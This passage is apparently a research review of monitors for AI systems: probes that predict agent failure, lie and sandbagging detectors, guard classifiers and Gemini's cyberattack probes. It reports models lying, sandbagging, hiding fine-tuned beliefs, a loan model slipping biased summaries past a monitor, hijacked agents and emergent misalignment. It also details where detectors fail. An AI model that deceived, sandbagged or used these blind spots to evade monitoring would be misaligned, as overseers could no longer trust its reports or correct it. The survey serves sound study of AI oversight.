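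*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on an agent's activations can predict failure after one or two rounds. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, a probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. In a simulated web shop with another model, the AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

Such scores may reflect how hard the tasks are, as they can with robots. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. A typical AUROC is calculated from pairs of runs, more than 99.9% of which differ in task or model, so the paper also reports an AUROC calculated using only pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. The table shows the results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models.

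| Information available | All runs compared | Same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of other attempts, nothing from the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last row has the best score in one column and a score no better than guessing in the other. In 67,000 runs by a much stronger coding model, the detector stayed at about 0.50 within tasks even after 20 turns. When the researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping runs early helped only if the detector reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within tasks. The early monitors they tested, including published ones, scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

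A detector can also learn to recognise which model produced a run. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven recent models that each tried to fix the same 500 software problems. Their detectors were given the text of a run but not the name of the model that wrote it. When comparing two models' runs on the same problem, the detectors scored about 0.68 if the generally weaker model had failed and 0.42 if the stronger one had. They tended to flag the weaker model whether or not it had failed.

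The number of other models that had failed a problem predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92 over all the runs, compared with about 0.62 for the detectors. Adding a detector's score to the problem's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve prediction. In terms of the ideal predictor, the detectors had learned something about the task and the policy but almost nothing about the current state.

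Attempts by the same model at the same problem can end differently, so there is something about individual runs to predict. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to such differences. Some of this variation may depend on choices the agent has yet to make, which no early detector could observe. Their detectors were also simple, mostly counting words, so a stronger one might predict more.

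Research agents show how later choices can make early signs useless. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. At the end of a run, this score predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither it nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all were below 0.70. (These figures compare different questions, so part of the 0.85 may come from recognising hard ones.)

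The agents often changed direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began with headmasters who became ambassadors, then tried Nobel laureates' teachers, and found a useful lead only when it combined the clues. Its early confidence was about searches it soon abandoned. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch like this. Confidence became much more informative after the last switch, but an operator can't tell at the time which switch is the last. In Li and colleagues' experiments, letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway.

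The evidence on transfer to new agents and benchmarks is mixed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes a detector of falsely reported success that transferred to new models but not to new subject areas. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) found that one predictor's transfer errors were concentrated in particular agents, so an average over many agents could hide them.

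The sharpest failure to transfer involves a different target, agents that an attacker has hijacked through instructions hidden in what they read. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one benchmark scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on another, while the same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other tasks from that second benchmark. The study found that superficial content separated hijacked from normal runs within each benchmark, which gave the detectors a shortcut that did not work on the other. A ready-made monitor trained on neither benchmark did transfer.

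## Detecting when a language model is lying

A language model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, so a model's accuracy does not show whether it is honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest.

Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually compare its answers under neutral conditions with its answers under pressure, as Hopkins and colleagues do. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can expose, and other lies may be harder to catch.

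The definition also doesn't require an intent to deceive. EleutherAI, an AI research group, contrasts it with the traditional philosophical definition, in which the speaker must want the listener to believe the falsehood. A public test set counts one transcript as deceptive even though it would fool no reader. In it, a model notes that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

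### Doubts about the labels

Smith and colleagues doubt that current examples show strategic deception, such as bluffing in poker, because the supposed lie may be a reflex, role-play or a sincere statement of a changed belief.

A dog that keeps whining to go out and play, even when its owner is plainly sceptical, may well be acting on reflex. It is harder to tell whether a model that learned to assess loan applications had a plan to hide information or just a habit of phrasing. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor.

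Role-play complicates tests of lie detectors because many test sets rely on fictional scenes. In one scene from *The MASK Benchmark*, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also narrated its posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write prompts like these, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who speaks a false line isn't lying, so a detector may be right not to flag an answer like this.

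A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. But when they told it to stop role-playing in the fictional scenes, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. If the Qwen prompt changed its belief, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, although the usual test would label it a lie.

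Written reasoning partly resolves these doubts, since a model that states its intention to deceive is hard to misread. But a test set built on such evidence labels a model as honest whenever it deceives without writing about it, so the test set can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of writing about deception. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on doubtful examples might still work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently demonstrate that it does.

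### Early successes and a harder benchmark

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a hopeful result in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. They instructed a model either to be honest or to deceive, recorded its activations on statements of fact, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. The probe scores a reply by averaging its scores for the individual words. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, it reportedly flagged at least 96% of the deceptive replies in a set of role-play scenarios, which differed greatly from the statements in its training data.

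Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of single words instead of each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. It would still be useful, but it would miss more than a quarter of them.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) had claimed even broader transfer for a detector that doesn't need the model's activations. After a suspected lie, the model answers a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a logistic regression uses the answers to predict whether it lied. The only lies in the training data were GPT-3.5's lies about factual questions, but the detector also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on sycophantic lies and on lies in a sales scenario.

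*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., November 2025) covers a wider range of prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that both kinds of detector had a balanced accuracy near 0.5 in many of its settings.

However, some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. One setting uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the wording is harmless. In an earlier version of this setting, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often chose a wrong option and then told the user it was trying to disrupt their plan, which is hardly an attempt to deceive.

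Cooney and colleagues also had another model check the answer key for this setting, using replies from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model rejected the official answer for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Even if every reply with a rejected answer were mislabelled, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77, the average of 0.87 and 0.66. Label errors on this scale could therefore lower a detector's score substantially, but they could not reduce a good detector's score to chance.

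### Training on many kinds of lie

The detectors may have transferred poorly because they had learned from text the model hadn't produced itself. In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested this by collecting lies that models told of their own accord under pressure. They gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

The settings include false statements of fact, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, and sandbagging (pretending to be less capable, as the chess model does). In another setting, the researchers showed models a few questions in which a star marked the right answer, then a question in which it marked a wrong one. Asked how best to record data on fish populations, one model chose the starred answer, "graph", over the correct one, "chart". It explained its choice in terms of comparing quantities and did not mention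 the star.

The researchers first asked models whether a transcript contained a lie. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording, and smaller models were near chance. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

The highest scores may overstate how well the method works. The labels came from GPT-5, which also judged transcripts but had extra background information, so the evaluation partly compared a large prompted model with a similar model. In some debate settings, the prompt also explicitly told the model to lie, which makes detection trivial from the whole transcript.

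Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer the same question with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples of each, and tested on the other half, which changes the task while keeping the model fixed. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the same model with a prompt alone, and larger prompted models often did better. FailBench reported a similar result for robot failures, where specialised judges did no better than the general models they started from.

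More training did not close the gap, and neither did combining more datasets. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

Transfer between particular types was uneven. Detectors of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms of sycophancy, while detectors trained on other lies mostly missed sandbagging. The exception was a detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability involving ASCII, or plain text characters, which also worked well on the chess lies. In both settings the model makes itself look less able than it is, so the detector may have learned a signal of feigned inability, which would support the moderate claim for a very small family. But the chess prompts also contain a board drawn in ASCII characters, which may partly explain the transfer.

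Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the general failure. The first is that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, it might pick an answer because of the star and then invent a reason from the content of the question. Training it to admit the lie would be futile, because it would have no information about the lie to report. Asking about "the AI" gave better results, which fits this explanation, since an outside reader doesn't need insight into its own workings.

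Some of the labelled lies may instead be reflexes, as Smith and colleagues warned. An unsure model might change its answer because the wording changed, with no aim to mislead. The GPT-5 check changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message. Role-play may also have changed the model's beliefs, so the detector may have learned to spot a change of context instead of lying.

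Under each explanation, a detector can score well in training by learning what a setting looks like, but the remedies differ. Better labels would help if many of the statements labeled as lies were reflexes or sincere, but they won't help a detector that relies on self-report if the model has no access to its own reasons.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted models whose hidden beliefs are easier to verify, so they fine-tuned 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Like the model that secretly treats its user as female, each one reveals its secret only in its written reasoning. One model fabricates academic citations about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

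A model could have learned to write such reasoning by rote, so the researchers also posed new questions where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. The older Qwen acted on its hidden belief about the user's gender in 60% of cases, and the newer one did so in 78%. Perfect scores were unlikely because a sensible reply often didn't require the belief.

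The researchers then tested three detectors trained on prompted lies: their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the classifier that uses unrelated questions, and a new probe called Did-You-Lie, which uses the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when someone asks whether it has just lied. They trained every detector afresh for each model, so the kind of lie and how the model came to tell it changed between training and testing, but the model stayed the same. The table gives median scores.

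| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold had become almost useless.

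Cooney and colleagues put the hidden-gender instructions into a prompt for an unmodified Qwen model to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the new subject. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so they failed on this kind of secret even without fine-tuning. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning, not the subject, had weakened its signal.

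A prompted judge that could read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had discarded any test case in which the reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. The judge would lose this advantage with a model whose reasoning did not reveal the belief.

All four detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models tested, which ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. But this comparison covers only lies the models were prompted to tell. Models can also confess falsely. An unmodified Llama 3.3 70B said it had a hidden objective when it did not, so a detector that relies on a model's answers about itself may be using answers that carry no information.

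### What a judge can infer without reading activations

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some of the models had extra training that changed how they lied. For instance, one version of Gemma insisted that Somalia was a type of pasta. EleutherAI led for most of the month and finished just behind another team on the public leaderboard.

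EleutherAI's main detector uses a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then breaks the reply into factual claims. Finally, it decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the two options reversed the second time to cancel any preference for whichever option comes first. This method had an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.758 for a simpler prompted judge. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the average only to 0.945.

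The team that overtook EleutherAI reached about 0.97 with a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a strong detector, but teams could submit to the same leaderboard repeatedly, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch new kinds of lie.

EleutherAI also tested whether a judge can detect lies when the reply contains no clues. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges still told the groups apart, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

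The judges seem to have inferred what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves, since models learn from much of the same text. Qwen 3.5 9B's ability to answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions matched on whether the judge knew the answer, its ability to separate the groups was indistinguishable from chance. Judges were also at chance when the denials concerned the model itself and there was no outside fact to check.

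A judge can detect lies about trivia very well just by checking facts. This method should transfer to any subject on which the judge and the suspect know the same things. It helps little when the suspect knows more than the judge, or when the lie is about the suspect's own goals.

Activations may be more useful than output probabilities when a model lies with confidence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9b prompted to deceive. As the model put more probability on its false answers, the AUROC of a detector based on output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of a detector based on activations stayed near 0.95. The test covered only one model and one way of producing lies.

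### Probes that reverse

The contest also showed how unreliable a fixed probe can be. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, which often did well on the development data but no better than chance on the leaderboard. After the contest, the team tested five of them on datasets covering factual lies, secrets, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset, but on at least one new dataset it gave lies significantly lower deception scores than honest replies.

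EleutherAI interprets the probes as picking up real signals whose meaning depends on the context. The reversed probe that Ying and colleagues found shows how this can happen. It was trained on data from their expectation-inverted set, so it had learned something related to truth, but with the labels reversed.

A reversed probe is more dangerous than a random one because it tends to label lying models as honest. EleutherAI therefore kept only one linear probe in its final entry. The entry used this probe only when the transcript involved tools, such as a web search, and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

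### High scores for the wrong reason

A detector can also score well because the honest and dishonest examples differ in a way unrelated to lying. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that use embeddings (numerical summaries of a text). The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the test mixed several models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

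The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could tell two models apart even when both were honest. Such a detector would be useless to an operator who has one model and wants to know whether it is holding back.

Prompted judges have a related weakness. Lin and colleagues found that they rated incorrect answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. An honest model that is bad at a subject would therefore look more suspicious to them than a skilled one.

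*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes comparing a model's answers to several wordings of one question. A model that lacks a skill should fail in much the same way each time, whereas one that feigns inability, or sandbags, has to choose how to fail and may choose differently. Lin and colleagues report that such a check caught 67% of sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases. Honest failures may not always be consistent, though, since language models that don't know an answer sometimes give many different ones.

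The prompts can also give a probe a shortcut. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject and tested it on others, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The AUROC was 1.0 for all six train-test pairs. But Nyoma elicited every lie with the same role-play template, an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer with a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe could have got a perfect score by recognising the game.

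A harder test in the same study changed both the model and the way of producing lies. Different models don't share activation coordinates, so Nyoma used relative representations, which describe an input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs. The mean AUROC was 0.821. This is better evidence of a shared signal than the perfect scores, because the template alone can't explain it. However, the two ways of producing lies may still have something else in common.

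*Rift* also tries to distinguish lying from being wrong. Nyoma trained one small model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appears, and another to give the same wrong answers all the time. When giving wrong answers, the first model had more complex activations than the second, with 2.1 to 2.3 times as much of their content outside the eight strongest directions. Nyoma attributes this to a conflict between the wrong answers and what the first model has learned. But only the first model's prompts contained the trigger word, which may account for some of the difference. A model that switches answers at a trigger may also be responding automatically rather than lying.

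### Finding the part that transfers

If lies share no single signal, an engineer could build a separate probe for each kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe raised the average AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers made those choices after seeing the results, whereas an operator would have to know in advance which type of lie to expect.

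More varied training data has not reliably helped either. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on a broader set of lies, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restrict what a probe can learn from. Before training the probe, they aim to remove any activations that separate honest from deceptive replies only in the training data.

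Real activations are too numerous and too tangled to sort one by one this way, so Yoo and Skapars first found the principal components of the training data, which are perpendicular directions in activation space ordered by how much the data vary along them. They then kept the first 100 components and looked for a small subset on which a probe would transfer.

The probe was trained on role-play lies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested on the same model's lies in three new tasks. In one, a simulated trader reports on an insider trade. In another, the trader confirms an insider trade, and the third involves sandbagging. An ordinary probe already did well on the confirmation task (AUROC 0.874), so the other two are more informative.

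To find the best subset, a program added one component at a time. At each step it trained a separate probe on the role-play data for each possible addition, then kept the component that most improved the AUROC on the new task. It stopped after an average of 15 components for the trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. The program used the new task's labels to choose the components, but not to train the probes.

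| Probe | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language-model judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new task itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A few directions in the role-play data therefore contain nearly all the information a linear probe needs for the new tasks. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical claim, because the training data contain a signal that transfers, even though ordinary training fails to isolate it.

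These components are hard to find without labels from the new task. The ordinary probe's most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values along each component, and had it describe the component and rate how well the contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the top score twice.

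Without any data from the new tasks, this method achieved 78% of the possible improvement on the trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Sandbagging was also the type of lie that Hopkins and colleagues' detectors mostly missed unless trained on something similar. Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples of sandbagging to get the remaining improvement, but labelled examples don't exist for kinds of lie that nobody has discovered yet.

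## Classifiers for harmful text and dangerous requests

Harmful text is easier to label than a lie, because a person can check a request or an answer against a rule without finding out what the model believes. Developers use these labels to train harm classifiers, also called guard models, which read a user's request, a chatbot's answer or both, and flag whatever seems harmful. A classifier that reads only the request is also a failure predictor, since it scores the request before the chatbot answers.

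### Learning the categories or reading the rules

The traditional method is to write rules, have people label thousands of texts according to those rules, and train a classifier on the labeled texts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the rules and has to infer them from what the flagged texts have in common. If a rule forbids instructions for building weapons, and every flagged example happens to mention guns, the classifier may learn to flag guns. Any change to the rules also requires retraining the classifier.

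Llama Guard, a series of guard models from Meta, mostly follows this method. Each version is a language model fine-tuned on labelled conversations to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name the kind of harm from a list of categories. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that the list has 14 categories, and *CourtGuard* (2026) also tests the newer Llama Guard 4 with a category list. The list is part of the model's prompt, so a developer can edit it, but the model was still trained on examples labelled under the original list.

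OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 with 20 or 120 billion parameters, classifies text using written rules that a developer supplies along with the text. The model reasons about how the rules apply before it gives a verdict. The rules don't have to concern harm in the usual sense. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could look for posts about cheating, and a review site for fake reviews. The model can also work from a fixed list, and *Reasoned Safety Alignment* tested it with Llama Guard's 14 categories as its rules.

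In one medical request, a user asks for the steps to prepare and give a "nutrient enema" using solutions made for intravenous feeding. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels this harmful because it is not a standard use of the solutions and could cause infection or injury if an untrained person tried it. The rules matter here because someone without medical knowledge might take the request for a routine nursing question.

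If the user is caring for a relative at home, a rule against unqualified professional advice would probably forbid a step-by-step answer. A reference service for hospital staff might allow one that explains the risks. A pharmacist writing a warning about the practice needs much of the same information. The request is identical in all three cases, so a classifier that reads only the request will be wrong in at least one. The user's age can also matter. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published written rules for gpt-oss-safeguard that cover dangerous challenges, romantic role-play and other risks to teenagers.

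Written rules therefore define what counts as failure, the one thing that the ideal predictor of failure can't work out from behaviour, but the model still has to apply them correctly. In OpenAI's internal test, the model received several sets of rules at once and got credit for a text only if its verdict was right under every set. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it started from. This scoring understates how often both models apply a single set of rules correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated sets would score only 48%.

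Fine-tuning helped here but mostly didn't help judges of robot failure in unfamiliar settings, perhaps because OpenAI trained the model to apply rules instead of to recognise particular harms. But the test used OpenAI's own rules. If these resembled the rules in training, the gain could be smaller with other rules, such as those of a gaming forum. On ToxicChat, a public set of user requests to a chatbot, F1 rose only from 76.7% to 79.3%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that applies written rules. Such a model is most useful when the rules are new or change often, because nobody has those labels then.

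Some rules are impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. A guard can perfectly enforce "never output this password" but not "never output a program that runs forever", because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. A guard that blocked all such programs would also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often a guard makes mistakes in practice.

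### Finance, medicine and law

Choi and colleagues tested whether existing guard models work on specialist subjects. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a user who wants to hide one is asking for help to mislead someone. A classifier without that knowledge may label the request harmless.

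They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful texts that get flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the texts are harmful, a classifier that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67%. So a classifier with a middling F1 may be of little use. The table gives F1 scores on users' requests, with the average over six public test sets for comparison.

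| Classifier | Finance | Medicine | Law | Public sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 36.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4% | 38.5% | 11.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 66.3% | 41.2% | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 84.8% | 77.7% | 85.7% | 75.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
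| ExpGuard | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 85.7% |

Whether a harm classifier transfers to a new subject evidently depends heavily on the classifier. OpenAI's moderation service missed almost every harmful request on specialist subjects, probably because a polite question about asset valuation contains no abuse, threats or sexual content. ShieldGemma also lost most of its accuracy. WildGuard and the strict Aegis-Guard did about as well on the specialist subjects as on the public sets, without special training for them.

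Scores on the public sets also vary widely. Llama Guard 3 scored 98.9% on the requests in HarmBench and 53.7% on ToxicChat. OpenAI's moderation service scored 79.0% on a set that OpenAI had published and 9.6% on HarmBench. Each set's builders defined harm in their own way, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. The share of harmful texts also differs between sets, which affects F1.

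Choi and colleagues' classifier, ExpGuard, had an advantage because its training data was made in the same way as the test data. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around each one. They made harmless requests by turning Wikipedia articles into instructions. Three language models then labelled the results.

Retraining ExpGuard without the specialist data is a fairer test of transfer. Its F1 on specialist requests fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's 84.4%. On chatbots' answers to such requests, its F1 fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, while WildGuard scored 77.4%. Specialist training therefore accounts for less than one point of ExpGuard's 15-point lead on answers. Many of the harmless answers in the data are refusals, which a classifier can recognise without medical knowledge.

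Some of the eight points that specialist data added on requests may not come from specialist knowledge. The harmful and harmless requests were produced by different procedures, so ExpGuard could have learned to tell them apart by style. Bankers among the researchers checked the finance labels and mostly agreed with the language models, but no doctor or lawyer checked the rest.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

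Checking every conversation with a guard model as capable as the chatbot could double the computation required. A probe adds almost none because it uses activations the chatbot has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's words or actions could have serious consequences. A conversation can be high-stakes without being harmful, such as when someone asks about chest pain and the chatbot responds appropriately.

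The training data were entirely synthetic. GPT-4o generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then user messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "trivial". They then trained several kinds of probe on the activations of one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

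The probe they chose, called an attention probe, learns two directions. For each token j (a word or piece of a word) with activations x_j, v · x_j measures how high the stakes seem, and q · x_j determines how much the token counts:

score = Σ_j w_j (v · x_j), where w_j = exp(q · x_j) / Σ_i exp(q · x_i)

The researchers applied the probes to six outside collections, including medical notes, requests to use software tools and conversations about mental health. Without training on any of them, the probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. They transferred well to new subjects and formats, though the model stayed the same. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting noticeably improved the probe.

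McKenzie and colleagues also dropped ambiguous conversations from the outside collections, so the test was easier than real use in that respect. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although human labellers largely agreed with those labels. Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

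Detectors of high stakes may transfer better than detectors of lying because high stakes are more like a topic than an event. The text usually shows that a conversation is about a wound or a large sum of money, but it may not show what the speaker believes.

### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to distinguish from ordinary security work, such as checking one's own code for weaknesses. They trained most of the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on very long inputs made by placing a request next to entire codebases. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens.

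An attention probe can miss a short harmful request in such an input. Suppose q · x is 5 for one token that indicates harm and 0 for all the others. In an input of 100 tokens, that token has a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99), or 0.60. In an input of a million tokens, its weight is about 0.00015, so the harmless code determines the score.

Kramár and colleagues therefore built a probe that computes the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. In the example, the telling token has a weight of 0.94 within its window, however long the input is. The table gives the error rates of several methods for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

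| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as prompted judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

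The attention probe went from missing one attack in ten to missing nearly nine in ten, although the subject and the model were the same. The activations still contained the signal, since the probe with windows detected it without training on long inputs. The signal was also still present for some of the robot detectors that failed after a change.

Relying on the highest-scoring tokens alone causes the opposite problem. An input of a million tokens gives the probe a million chances to raise a false alarm, and it flagged 44% of harmless long inputs. It missed few multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

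The windows solved the problem they were designed for, but they still missed a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns, even though the training data included such attacks. A ten-token window may not contain enough of the harmful intent when it is spread over a conversation. Training on long inputs worked about as well as the windows overall but used 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues found no method that was best under every change.

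A cheaper way to get accurate results was to have the probe classify the clear cases and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of inputs sent on, the combination made fewer errors than either model alone, although the uncertainty was large. Google has since added probes based on this work to Gemini. The main experiments cover only cyberattacks, so they do not show whether a probe trained on that subject would detect a request about a dangerous biological virus.

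### Does bad behaviour have a direction of its own?

If a model represented bad behaviour in general, one probe might cover subjects that nobody had thought to label. The most suggestive evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, including the claim that AI should enslave humans.

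The same kind of insecure code did not have this effect when users in the training examples requested it for a security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code that also affects how it answers a question about humans and AI.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared one fine-tuned model's activations during bad and good answers and took the difference as a "misalignment direction". Removing this direction also suppressed bad behaviour in versions of the model fine-tuned on other data. Of the nine components added to their smallest fine-tuned model, six contributed to misbehaviour in general and two only to misbehaviour within the subject of the training data.

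In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found an internal feature of GPT-4o, associated with toxic characters, that predicted whether a fine-tuned version of the model would misbehave broadly.

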